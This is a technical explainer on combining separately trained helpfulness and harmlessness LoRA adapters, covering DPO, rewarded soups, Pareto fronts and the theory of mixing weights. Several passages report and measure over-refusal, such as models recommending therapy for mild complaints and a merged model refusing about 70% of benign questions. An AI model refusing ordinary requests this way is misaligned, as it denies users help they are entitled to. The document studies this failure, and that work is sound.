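# Composing separate helpfulness and safety adapters for multi-objective alignment

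## The trade-off between helpfulness and safety, and what a LoRA adapter is

Alignment training adjusts a language model that has already learned to predict text so that its answers suit its users. Two common objectives are helpfulness, which means doing what the user asks well, and harmlessness, which means not assisting with injury or crime and not producing abuse. Developers often train one model on both. They can instead train a small add-on, called a LoRA adapter, for each objective, leaving the original model unchanged, and then combine the adapters in whatever proportions they want.

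The two objectives pull apart on fairly ordinary requests. Suppose a user is designing a game about robbing a convenience store and wants realistic ways for the robbers to escape. Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, put this request to several versions of one model. The version with a helpfulness update described sneaking past the clerk and looking for an unguarded exit. The two versions that included a harmlessness update both opened with an objection about what one can do in reality, and one of them went on to rule out games with any cruel behaviour, "simulated or otherwise". Most people would side with the helpful version here. On another prompt, about using force or deception to traffic people abroad, the comparison comes out the other way: the helpfulness-trained model advised enlisting a large and powerful organisation,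 and the harmlessness-trained one called the plan unethical and illegal. (These were probably full fine-tunes and not adapters, since the training settings that Liang and colleagues list include no LoRA rank.)

A developer who wants a model that gets both requests right can train it once on all the data, or train separate adapters and combine them. The question is which approach gives better trade-offs between helpfulness, harmlessness and general capability. A model trained on both kinds of example can learn that a robbery in a game differs from a real one. Separate adapters are each trained on only one kind, and nothing in their training determines how their sum will handle the convenience-store request. The case for separate training is mostly practical. Changing the balance of objectives in a jointly trained model usually means training it again. With separate adapters, a developer can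 change the proportions in seconds, and can add a third objective with one more round of training instead of starting over.

### How LoRA changes a model

A language model consists largely of weight matrices, which multiply the vectors passing through the network. Full fine-tuning changes every entry of every matrix. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed something much cheaper, low-rank adaptation. They freeze a pretrained matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, and train two thin matrices beside it: $B$, of size $d \times r$, and $A$, of size $r \times k$, where the rank $r$ is far smaller than $d$ or $k$. An input $x$ to the layer then produces the output

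$$h = W_0 x + \frac{\alpha}{r} BAx,$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant that the developer sets. The product $\Delta W = \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$ is the adapter's weight update, and $B$ and $A$ taken separately are its LoRA factors. (The distinction matters once there are two adapters, because averaging the factors and averaging the updates generally give different matrices.)

Training starts with random numbers in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so their product is zero and the model initially behaves exactly like the frozen model. If $A$ also started at zero, neither matrix would ever change, because the gradient for each contains the other as a factor. Hu and colleagues draw the entries of $A$ from a Gaussian distribution. PEFT, a software library for this kind of training, also sets $B$ to zero but by default draws the entries of $A$ from a different random distribution, according to Hugging Face's *LoRA*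 documentation.

A 4096 by 4096 matrix, a common size in models with around 7 billion parameters, has 16,777,216 entries. At rank 16, $B$ has $4096 \times 16 = 65{,}536$ entries and $A$ has as many again, so the adapter trains 131,072 numbers, which is 1/128 of the full matrix, or 0.78%. However, $\Delta W$ then has rank at most 16, so it can shift the layer's output along at most 16 independent directions. Hu and colleagues found that this kind of restriction did little harm to performance, and that a rank of one or two could suffice for GPT-3. But they tested tasks such as language understanding, summarising conversations and translating questions into database queries, so we can't infer from their result how much rank a model needs to learn when to refuse.

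With rank-4 adapters on two of the attention matrices in each layer, the saved file for an adapted GPT-3 shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, so a hundred adapted models would take about 354 gigabytes in total instead of 35 terabytes. A developer can also add $\Delta W$ into $W_0$ before deployment, which removes any slowdown, and subtract it later to recover the original weights. After merging, however, one batch of inputs can't easily use different adapters for different users.

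Combining adapters is also easy, at least mechanically. PEFT has a function that merges several adapters using a list of weights. Hugging Face's example merges one adapter at weight 0.7 with another at 0.3. Each of these is called a mixing weight, written $\lambda$.

Much of the research on combining models uses full fine-tuning and is based on task vectors. A task vector is the fine-tuned weights minus the weights that training started from. For a LoRA adapter, the task vector is the collection of its updates $\Delta W$, with zeros for every matrix that has no adapter, so developers can apply any method for adding task vectors to LoRA updates as well. Results measured on full fine-tunes may not carry over to LoRA, however, and this needs checking study by study.

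### Training an adapter for one objective

LoRA determines which parameters change during training. The data and the loss function determine the objective. For helpfulness and harmlessness, the data are usually comparisons, each consisting of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the comparisons in two steps. Developers first train a reward model $r(x,y)$, a network that outputs one number for a prompt and response, by minimising

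$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The loss falls as the preferred response's score rises relative to the rejected one's. It is based on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of a person preferring one response depends only on the difference between the two scores.

In the second step the language model $\pi$ writes responses of its own, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts its weights to maximise

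$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The KL divergence measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model before this step. The penalty limits this change because a reward model is accurate only on text resembling its training data, so a language model that drifts far enough can get high scores for bad answers. It is less clear how much the penalty matters in practice. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set its coefficient to 0.001 and suspected that they could have done without it.

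With LoRA, the second step trains only $A$ and $B$. *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) trained one LoRA adapter for LLaMA-7B per reward model in this way, on tasks such as summarisation and question answering, and then interpolated the trained weights.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets rid of the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the penalised objective above has a known best solution: a model whose probability for each response is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Solving for the reward gives

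$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x),$$

where $Z(x)$ is a normalising constant, a sum over all possible responses that is far too expensive to compute. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and there $Z(x)$ cancels. Substituting into the reward model's loss leaves a loss on the language model itself:

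$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\rho_w - \rho_l)\big)\big],\qquad \rho_w = \log \frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)},$$

where $\rho_l$ is the same log-ratio for the rejected response $y_l$.

Each training step makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, with the largest updates for pairs the model currently ranks in the wrong order. LoRA suits this loss well because, if the frozen weights are the starting model, switching off the adapter gives the reference model. Training therefore doesn't need a second copy of the model in memory.

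### What the labelled data look like

Two public datasets supply much of the training data for these objectives. One is HH-RLHF, from Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. Crowdworkers chatted with language models and chose between two responses at each turn. In the helpfulness part, they asked for assistance and chose the more helpful and honest response. In the harmlessness part, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the *more harmful* response. The reported counts add up to about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons. The two parts come from different conversations, so each pair of responses is labelled for only one objective.

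*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), from Peking University, labels the same pair for both helpfulness and safety. It contains 44,600 prompts, 265,000 question-and-answer pairs and 166,800 preference comparisons. Its safety labels cover 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) and *Suan* (2026) still use both datasets in their experiments.

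Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, an earlier project from the same university, illustrate the double labelling with the prompt "How to become a serial killer":

| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Refuses and mentions the legal risks | Answers more completely, with better structure |
| More helpful | | ✓ |
| More harmless | ✓ | |
| Safety label | Harmless | Harmful |

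A helpfulness adapter trained on this pair learns to make B more likely and A less likely, while a harmlessness adapter learns the reverse. When the two adapters are added, the one with the stronger effect determines which response becomes more likely. A joint method can instead apply a rule to both labels. In a baseline built by Liang and colleagues, the rule is to prefer the more helpful response if both are safe and the more harmless one otherwise.

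There is a trap in the labels. In the harmlessness data of Dai and colleagues, $y_w$ stands for the *more harmful* response, because they use the data to train a cost model, which should give high scores to harm. Anyone who feeds those pairs to DPO unchanged will train a harmful model. (Liang and colleagues did train harmful models, on purpose, by swapping the labels.)

### Comparing models on two objectives

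Once there are two scores, "better" needs a definition. The scores in this table are invented, on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | none |
| B | 7 | 6 | none |
| C | 6 | 5 | B |
| D | 4 | 8 | none |
| E | 3 | 8 | D |

One model dominates another if it scores at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. B dominates C because it scores higher on both objectives, and D dominates E because it is equally harmless and more helpful. Nobody has a reason to pick C or E, however they weigh helpfulness against harmlessness. The remaining models, A, B and D, form the Pareto front, which is the set of models for which no objective can improve without another getting worse. The true front for language models is unknown, so researchers compare the fronts that different training procedures reach.

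Joint training means training one model on all the objectives together, either by mixing their data or by summing their rewards. Summing rewards is a case of scalarization, which combines several rewards into one with a fixed formula, usually a weighted sum $\mu_1 r_1 + \mu_2 r_2$. The preference weights $\mu$ represent how much each objective matters. With weights of 0.5 each, B has the highest total in the table (6.5, against 6 for D and 5.5 for A). With weights of 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness, A has the highest total, at 7.6.

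Tracing a whole front by scalarization requires a separate training run for each value of $\mu$, so covering 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 takes eleven runs. Training two separate adapters takes only two runs, after which the developer can vary $\lambda$ without further training. However, $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are not equivalent, so giving the two adapters equal mixing weights doesn't guarantee a model that serves the two objectives equally.

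A weighted sum can also miss parts of the front. Without B in the table, C would join the front, because neither A nor D dominates it. But C would never have the highest weighted sum, because it beats A only when helpfulness has a weight below 0.5 and beats D only when that weight is above 0.6. Dai and colleagues avoid fixed weights by maximising the helpfulness reward subject to a limit on expected harm. Their algorithm adjusts the penalty for harm during training.

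Hypervolume reduces a front to a single number. In two dimensions, it is the area of the region that the front dominates, measured from a chosen reference point. From (0, 0), the front above covers a height of 8 for helpfulness between 0 and 4, 6 between 4 and 7, and 2 between 7 and 9, which gives $32 + 18 + 4 = 54$. Without B and C, the area falls to 42. A larger area is better under this convention, but Rame and colleagues measure the area on the other side of the curve, up to an ideal point, so a smaller area is better in their results. Hypervolume also depends on the reference point and the scale of each reward, so comparing values from different papers is mostly meaningless.

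### Two sides of harmlessness, and capability

A model can score well on harmlessness alone by refusing every request. Bai and colleagues ran into this problem early in their project, when many of their models gave the same exaggerated reply to any remotely sensitive question, for instance recommending therapy to users who expressed the slightest displeasure. They reasoned that replying "I can't answer that" is probably enough to score very well on provocative prompts, and is easier to learn than being helpful. The labelling made the problem worse because crowdworkers had picked the more harmful response each time, so the data contained little information about what a really good reply to a harmful request looks like. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed the problem.

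Measuring harmlessness therefore means tracking both how often the model complies with harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones (over-refusal). Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) show how far the two can diverge in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*. They trained small reward models (versions of GPT-2 and SmolLM2, without LoRA) on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, the harmlessness part, or both. They tested the models on pairs of responses from XSTest, a test suite for exaggerated caution, where one response refuses and the other answers. The harmlessness-only models scored the correct response higher 98.7% of the time when refusing was right, but only 5.8% of the time when answering was right, far below the 50% expected from guessing. The helpfulness-only models showed the opposite pattern, with 11.5% when refusing was right and 91.4% when answering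 was right. The models trained on both parts reached 86.1% and 63.9%, respectively.

Tanwar and Atanasova stress that mixed training often falls short of the specialists, and on each of these two tests the mixed models do score below the matching specialist. Averaged over both tests, though, the mixed models score 75% and each specialist scores close to 52%, about what guessing would give. These are reward models, which don't write answers, so the results are weak evidence of how combined adapters would behave. They do show that a specialist's score on its own test is a poor measure of its overall judgement.

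Ignoring over-refusal can reverse a comparison between models. On Llama-3.1-8B, Liang and colleagues combined helpfulness and harmlessness updates from models trained with PPO, and separately from models trained with DPO. The PPO version scored higher on both harmlessness (5.93 against 3.25) and helpfulness (2.47 against 2.00), but it refused about 70% of a set of benign factual questions, while the DPO version refused about 10%.

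Capability is a third axis, because a model can become safer and more pleasant to talk to while getting worse at reasoning or recalling facts. Researchers call this loss an alignment tax. Bai and colleagues tested for it on standard benchmarks of knowledge and language understanding, using models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Helpfulness and harmlessness training badly hurt the small models' results. At 13 and 52 billion parameters, it improved results when the prompt had no worked examples and left them roughly unchanged when the prompt included a few. Bai and colleagues warned that experiments on small models alone could mislead. Rame and colleagues and Liang and colleagues used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which is below the sizes where Bai and colleagues reported a gain. However, newer models are much more capable than 2022 models of the same size, so the threshold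 may well have moved.

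## Rewarded soups: interpolating separately trained weights

The simplest way to combine separately trained models is to average their weights. Rame and colleagues turned this into a method for balancing several rewards, which they call rewarded soups. The name comes from *Model soups* (2022), which averages models trained on one objective with different settings, such as learning rates, to get a single more accurate model. In a rewarded soup, the models are trained with the same settings but on different rewards, and the developer chooses how much each contributes to the average after training.

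The procedure is short:

1. Start one training run per reward, all from the same model. Run $i$ maximises only $R_i$ and ends with weights $\theta_i$.
2. Draw candidate mixing weights $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_N$ that are non-negative and add up to 1. For each candidate, build the model $\sum_i \lambda_i \theta_i$, let it answer some validation prompts, and score the answers with whatever reward the user cares about.
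3. Deploy the model with the best score.

The second step requires only generating and scoring text, with no training, and the final model is as large and as fast as each of the models being averaged. With LoRA, the frozen weights $W_0$ are the same in every run, so averaging the models gives $W_0 + \sum_i \lambda_i \Delta W_i$ for each adapted matrix.

Averaging the weights of two good models could easily produce a bad one, because a neural network's output is not a linear function of its weights. Rame and colleagues therefore state two working hypotheses about models that share a starting point, and most of their experiments test these hypotheses.

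### The two hypotheses

The first is linear mode connectivity. For every reward $R_k$ and every choice of mixing weights,

$$R_k\Big(\sum_i \lambda_i \theta_i\Big) \;\ge\; \sum_i \lambda_i R_k(\theta_i).$$

An interpolated model must score at least as high on each reward as the corresponding weighted average of the specialists' scores. Take models A and D from the invented table in the previous section, which score (9, 2) and (4, 8) for helpfulness and harmlessness. An equal interpolation of the two must score at least 6.5 for helpfulness and 5 for harmlessness. Model B's scores of (7, 6) would meet this requirement, but model C's scores of (6, 5) would be too low on helpfulness.

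The second hypothesis, Pareto optimality, is that the set of interpolated models, $\{\sum_i \lambda_i \theta_i\}$, contains a model for every point on the Pareto front. If this holds and a user's reward is a weighted sum $\sum_i \mu_i R_i$, then some $\lambda$ gives the best attainable model for that user. A model that maximises the weighted sum must lie on the front, because any model that dominated it would have a higher sum, and under the hypothesis some interpolated model has the same scores. "Attainable" means attainable with a given dataset, algorithm and hyperparameters, since a better training procedure would move the front. Rame and colleagues therefore test the hypothesis by comparing soups with jointly trained models, keeping everything else the same.

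The first hypothesis is much weaker than the second. B lies above the straight line between the two specialists, but a jointly trained model that scored (8, 7) would still dominate it. *Diffract* (2026) describes a real case, with continued pre-training on mathematics, code, general text and instructions instead of LoRA and alignment rewards. When the starting model had seen only 20 billion tokens, averages of two specialists scored below the line. At 400 billion tokens they fell roughly on it, and for a 7-billion-parameter model at 4 trillion tokens they were clearly above it. Larger and longer-trained models are evidently easier to average. But at every model size and length of pre-training, models trained directly on a mixture of the data did better than the averages.

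### When the straight path is safe

The term comes from *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), which trained two copies of a network on the same data in different random orders. It measures the error barrier, the highest error on the straight line between the two copies' weights minus the mean of the copies' own errors. The copies are linearly connected if the barrier is about zero.

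A shared starting point makes a large difference to whether separately trained weights can be interpolated. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020), image models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained weights ended up in one basin (a connected region of weights with low loss), whereas barriers of higher loss separated models trained from random weights. The fine-tuned models shared a basin even when they were trained on different kinds of picture, such as sketches and photographs. A mixture of the two models' weights did better than either model on clip art, which neither had trained on.

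Language models also seem like good candidates for weight interpolation. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) gives two reasons: fine-tuned versions share a very long training history and differ only by a small final update, and they have far more parameters than they need. Neither reason guarantees that interpolation will work. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) found that in text classification, models fine-tuned from a single pre-trained model can end up in a few separate basins, and that models in different basins can generalise differently.

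The evidence on interpolating LoRA adapters is mixed. In *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026), the loss barrier between pairs of adapters grew the longer they trained but stayed below 0.35 even for badly overfitted ones. In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) trained rank-32 adapters on Qwen3-4B to solve mathematics problems. Two runs with the same loss and different random seeds produced updates in quite different directions (a cosine similarity between 0.07 and 0.36, depending on the learning rate), yet the loss halfway between them was only 0.004 higher. However, *On the Construction and Implications of Low-Loss Valleys in LoRA-based Bayesian Inference* (2026) reports distinct barriers on the straight lines between independently trained adapters, and curved paths around them. Training length might explain some of this disagreement,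 although Rame and colleagues still got good fronts after doubling the number of training epochs for their news-summary adapters.

Nikolich and colleagues also report a sharp barrier between an adapter trained with DPO and one trained with a reward-weighted loss. DPO is a common way to train alignment adapters, but this result is weak evidence against averaging DPO adapters. The losses they quote for the second half of the path (3.82, 7.06 and 8.64) rise steadily to the DPO adapter's own loss of 8.64, while the loss at the other end is 2.25, so the path looks bad mainly because the DPO adapter itself has a high loss. Yet that adapter was the most accurate of the six they compared, solving 93.5% of a set of grade-school problems. Their loss measures how likely the model is to give the bare answer straight after the question, which penalises a model that has learned to write out long reasoning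 first. The DPO run also used a learning rate ten times smaller. The result is also weak evidence about alignment in general, because all these adapters learned from the same mathematics problems, and a pair of adapters trained to answer and to refuse the same request is probably a harder case.

### What a single mixing weight costs

In their theoretical analysis, Rame and colleagues assume that rewards are quadratic in the weights. This assumption is reasonable if the fine-tuned models stay close together, because any smooth function is roughly quadratic in a small enough region. They also assume that each run reaches the best weights for its own reward.

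In the easiest case, each reward falls off equally fast in every direction from its optimum:

$$R_i(\theta) = R_i(\theta_i) - \eta_i \lVert \theta - \theta_i \rVert^2.$$

The number $\eta_i$ is the curvature, which measures how much reward $i$ suffers when the weights move away from $\theta_i$. Setting the gradient of $\sum_i \mu_i R_i$ to zero gives

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_i \mu_i \eta_i \theta_i}{\sum_i \mu_i \eta_i}.$$

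This is a weighted average of the specialists, so interpolation can reach the exact optimum of joint training (Lemma 2 in the paper). The right mixing weights are proportional to $\mu_i\eta_i$, not $\mu_i$ alone. Suppose there is one parameter, with $R_1 = -\theta^2$ and $R_2 = -4(\theta-1)^2$, and the user cares equally about both rewards. The best value is $\theta = 0.8$, so the second specialist should get a mixing weight of 0.8. Equal mixing weights would give an average reward of −0.625 instead of −0.4.

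Real models have many parameters, and a parameter that matters a lot for one objective may matter little for another. Lemma 3 covers this case for two rewards, with a separate curvature $\eta_i^j$ for each reward $i$ and parameter $j$. Write $\mu$ for the preference weight on the second reward. The ideal position of parameter $j$, as a fraction of the way from $\theta_1$ to $\theta_2$, is

$$\hat\lambda^j = \frac{\mu\,\eta_2^j}{(1-\mu)\,\eta_1^j + \mu\,\eta_2^j}.$$

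These fractions generally differ between parameters, but a soup has only one $\lambda$ for all of them. The best single value $\bar\lambda$ is a weighted mean of the $\hat\lambda^j$, and the reward it loses is

$$\sum_j p_j\,(\bar\lambda - \hat\lambda^j)^2, \qquad p_j = \big((1-\mu)\eta_1^j + \mu\,\eta_2^j\big)\,(\theta_1^j - \theta_2^j)^2.$$

This is proportional to the variance of the ideal fractions. A parameter counts more in that variance the more the specialists differ on it and the more sensitive the rewards are to it.

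In an example with two parameters, the specialists are at $\theta_1 = (0,0)$ and $\theta_2 = (1,1)$. The first reward has curvatures (4, 1) and the second has (1, 4), so $R_1$ depends mostly on the first parameter and $R_2$ mostly on the second. The user weights both rewards equally.

| Model | Weights | $R_1$ | $R_2$ | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First specialist | (0, 0) | 0 | −5 | −2.5 |
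| Second specialist | (1, 1) | −5 | 0 | −2.5 |
| Best interpolation | (0.5, 0.5) | −1.25 | −1.25 | −1.25 |
| Ideal point | (0.2, 0.8) | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

The ideal model keeps the first parameter near the first specialist's value and the second near the second specialist's. No single $\lambda$ can do both, and the best one loses 0.45. Linear mode connectivity holds, since −1.25 is well above the −2.5 on the straight line. Pareto optimality fails because the ideal model scores higher than the soup on both rewards.

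To bound the loss in general, let $M$ be the largest ratio between the two rewards' curvatures for any parameter, taken whichever way round makes it larger. Let $\Delta_1 = R_1(\theta_1) - R_1(\theta_2)$ be the amount of the first reward that the second specialist gives up, and define $\Delta_2$ likewise. Then the loss is at most

$$\frac{\mu^2(1-\mu)^2\,(M\Delta_1-\Delta_2)(M\Delta_2-\Delta_1)}{\big(\mu(1-\mu)(M-1)^2+M\big)\big((1-\mu)\Delta_1+\mu\Delta_2\big)}.$$

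In the example, $M = 4$, $\Delta_1 = \Delta_2 = 5$ and $\mu = 0.5$, so the bound is exactly 0.45. The proof uses the Bhatia–Davis inequality, which limits the variance of a quantity confined to an interval. This limit is exact when the quantity takes only the two extreme values, which here are the fractions 0.2 and 0.8. If the two rewards have identical curvatures, $M = 1$ and the loss is zero.

A separate $\lambda$ for each parameter would fix the problem. Rame and colleagues point to existing merging methods that do this by estimating curvature from Fisher information matrices, but these matrices are difficult to compute for billions of parameters. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025), a later paper on motion generation, bounds the loss from interpolation under looser conditions, where the rewards are smooth and strongly concave near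 the optima.

The quadratic example probably doesn't describe helpfulness and safety very precisely. Refusing is close to all-or-nothing, so a harmlessness score could change abruptly somewhere along the line between two adapters, and a quadratic would fit it badly. The KL penalty in RLHF also keeps each run from reaching its reward's optimum. The example is more useful for showing that joint training, unlike a soup, can adjust each parameter according to which objective depends on it.

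### Averaging weights is roughly averaging predictions

Another way to understand a soup is to compare it with an ensemble, which runs both models and averages their outputs. Write $f(x,\theta)$ for the output on input $x$, and $\theta_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\theta_1 + \lambda\theta_2$ for the soup. The first specialist differs from the soup by $\lambda(\theta_1-\theta_2)$ and the second by $-(1-\lambda)(\theta_1-\theta_2)$. Expanding both outputs to first order around the soup gives

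$$f(x,\theta_1) \approx f(x,\theta_\lambda) + \lambda\,\nabla f^\top(\theta_1-\theta_2),$$
$$f(x,\theta_2) \approx f(x,\theta_\lambda) - (1-\lambda)\,\nabla f^\top(\theta_1-\theta_2).$$

The ensemble multiplies the first line by $1-\lambda$ and the second by $\lambda$, and the gradient terms cancel. This leaves $f(x,\theta_\lambda)$, with an error that grows with the squared distance between the specialists. This is Lemma 4, which Rame and colleagues adapted from earlier work on averaging. The analysis in *Model soups* contains a term that always favours the ensemble, but this term is small when the two models are similar or when the soup makes confident predictions. When Rame and colleagues tried both methods on image captions, the ensemble also did better, but it needed twice as much computation per answer.

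The comparison also suggests a problem for helpfulness and safety. Suppose that for the convenience-store game in the previous section, the helpful model opens with an answer 90% of the time and the harmless model 10% of the time. An equal average of their predictions answers half the time. If the two models have the same rates on the trafficking request, the average answers that half the time too, although the game request should be answered and the trafficking request refused. An ensemble can separate the two prompts no better than its best member does. A soup of nearby models has roughly the same limitation, but a jointly trained model needn't.

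### The LLaMA-7B experiments

Rame and colleagues first trained LLaMA-7B with LoRA on Alpaca, a dataset of instructions and responses, and then trained the LoRA adapters for each reward with PPO. They used public reward models from Hugging Face. Outputs during training were 16 to 32 tokens long, which is very short by today's standards.

| Task | Rewards | Jointly trained models for comparison |
|---|---|---|
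| News summaries (Reuters) | Completeness; faithfulness to the article | A full front, over many values of $\mu$ |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | Completeness; faithfulness to the post | A full front, over many values of $\mu$ |
| Technical questions (Stack Exchange) | Two models of answer quality | One, with equal preference weights |
| Film reviews | Two models of answer quality | One, with equal preference weights |
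| Assistant | Two models of answer quality (four in a further test) | One, with equal preference weights |

On each task with two rewards, the soups scored above the straight line between the specialists, as the first hypothesis requires. Their front also passed through the point reached by joint training on the averaged rewards. For the two summary tasks, Rame and colleagues computed hypervolume using a convention where lower is better. Joint training was about 8% better on news (0.340 against 0.367 for the soups), and the soups were less than 1% better on Reddit posts (1.176 against 1.186 for joint training). The two methods look roughly tied, and the soups needed only two training runs for each front.

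One article in the news experiment was about vigilante mobs in Malawi hunting supposed vampires. With all the weight on the completeness adapter, the summary mentioned the killings, the United Nations, the US embassy and the no-go zones. As $\lambda$ moved towards the faithfulness adapter, the summaries mostly got shorter, and the last one mentioned only vigilante violence, panic and death. The intermediate summaries remained grammatical. Perplexity (how improbable the text is under other language models) also changed gradually between the two ends, with no sign of broken text in the middle.

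The assistant experiment took its prompts from HH-RLHF, but it did not test helpfulness against safety. Its reward models all came from the OpenAssistant project and differed only in architecture and training procedure. They all scored how good an answer was, so their objectives barely conflicted. Averaging four adapters equally also worked, which shows that soups can combine more than two, but the objectives were again nearly the same. Later studies that do set helpfulness against harmlessness, such as *Evolutionary Soups* (2026), use rewarded soups as a baseline.

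### Opposed rewards

Rame and colleagues noticed that soups did best when the rewards were similar. Their clearest comparison is in image captioning, where they trained an existing captioning network with reinforcement learning, without LoRA and usually with the visual part frozen. The rewards were standard measures of overlap between a caption and human-written ones. With BLEU1 and ROUGE, soups and joint training had the same hypervolume, 0.140. With BLEU4 and ROUGE, which are more alike, soups did clearly better. Training on METEOR made the other scores worse, and joint training did better than soups when METEOR was paired with BLEU1.

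The results were similar for image generation, where Rewarded Soups trained about 10% of the weights of a 2.2-billion-parameter diffusion model. Soups beat joint training at balancing two measures of aesthetic quality. But joint training scored higher when the paper added a third reward for images that a detector considered safe for work. This reward conflicted with the other two because the detector flagged low-quality images less often. It is the closest the paper comes to a safety objective. One result from an image model with a crude detector doesn't settle the question for language models, but it suggests that averaging a safety adapter into a helpful model may work less well than training for both objectives jointly.

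They offer two explanations. Training on opposed rewards should push the weights further apart, which could break linear mode connectivity. Opposed rewards are also likely to have curvatures that differ more, which makes $M$ in Lemma 3 larger and the guarantee weaker.

In the cases where soups won, they could not have beaten joint training on its weighted reward if joint training had found the best model for that reward. Rame and colleagues suspect that averaging also reduces the noise of individual training runs, the usual benefit of model soups. If so, some of the advantage comes from averaging itself, and joint training could get it too by averaging several jointly trained runs.

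Another captioning result is evidence against strict Pareto optimality. Rame and colleagues interpolated between each specialist and a model trained jointly on BLEU1 and ROUGE with equal weights. The resulting front was better than the one from interpolating between the specialists alone, so the direct line between the specialists had missed some attainable models. A developer with enough compute for a third run may benefit from using it to train a joint midpoint. Later methods such as *Bone Soups* (2025) use jointly trained models for all the models they merge.

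### Choosing the mixing weights

The easiest choice is to set $\lambda = \mu$, so that a user who gives safety a preference weight of 0.3 gets 30% of the safety adapter. In the captioning experiment with BLEU1 and ROUGE, this came close to the best possible $\lambda$. It can't be a general rule, because in the quadratic theory the right mixing weights also depend on curvature. Curvature depends on the scale of the reward, which is fairly arbitrary for a reward model. Multiplying the safety reward by four would quadruple its curvature without moving its optimum, so the best $\lambda$ for the same $\mu$ would change.

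Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the rule in *The Missing Coefficients*. They trained 21 LoRA adapters for image captioning, one per reward, inferred simulated users' preference weights from their choices between outputs, and used those weights as $\lambda$. They then searched the 21 single adapters, their equal average and 20 random mixtures for a model with a higher inferred weighted reward. They found one in 125 of 126 cases, and it was always a single adapter. But a higher weighted reward may not mean a better model for the user. In a separate test on summaries of radiology reports, judged by language models simulating the users, mixing with $\lambda = \mu$ did much better than picking the candidate with the highest weighted reward.

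Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, tested interpolation on a real conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained LoRA adapters for Alpaca-7B on PKU-SafeRLHF data with MODPO, a version of DPO that adds a second objective through a reward model. The helpfulness weights ran from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, so most of the adapters were trained jointly on both objectives. For a target weight in between, such as 0.3, they averaged the two neighbouring adapters equally and compared the result with an adapter trained directly at that weight. They detected no difference in half of the ten comparisons. The mean gap in the harm score was 1.18, against 2.32 when using the nearest trained adapter, but the mean gap in helpfulness was slightly larger (1.11 against 1.06), and at a target of 0.9 the averaged adapter missed the intended helpfulness by a wide margin. Each average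 combined adapters trained at neighbouring weights, so interpolating between separately trained specialists at the two extremes will probably miss the target by more. Each adapter came from a single run, so some of the gap may be noise.

In practice it's safer to measure than to assume $\lambda = \mu$. With two adapters, a developer can try eleven values of $\lambda$ on validation prompts and plot both scores. The prompts should include harmless requests that look dangerous, to catch over-refusal. In steps of 0.1, there are 66 combinations for three adapters and 1,001 for five, and each one requires generating and scoring a new set of answers.

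Fitting a curve to a few measurements reduces the number of merged models that need to be evaluated. In *MAP*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) evaluate a modest number of merged models, fit a quadratic function of the mixing weights to each objective separately, and compute an approximate Pareto front from the fitted functions. They reason, as in the theory above, that the merged models lie close to the original, so a quadratic should be a fair approximation. For eight image classifiers, they found that the task vectors (from full models, not LoRA adapters) were 1% to 2% as large as the pre-trained weights. A quadratic in $N$ mixing weights has $(N+1)(N+2)/2$ unknowns, which is 6 for two models and 45 for eight.

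Jeong, Suzuki and Matsuo (2026), in *SLIM*, need fewer measurements because they require the mixing weights to add up to 1. They evaluate each model alone and each pair in equal parts, which makes three evaluations for two models and 36 for eight. For two models with scores $s_1$ and $s_2$ and a midpoint score $s_{12}$, the predicted score at $\lambda$ is

$$(1-\lambda)(1-2\lambda)\,s_1 + \lambda(2\lambda-1)\,s_2 + 4\lambda(1-\lambda)\,s_{12}.$$

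Suppose again that A and D are the specialists and B is their midpoint. Without building the model at $\lambda = 0.25$, we can use the formula to predict that it would score about 8.1 on helpfulness and about 4.3 on harmlessness.

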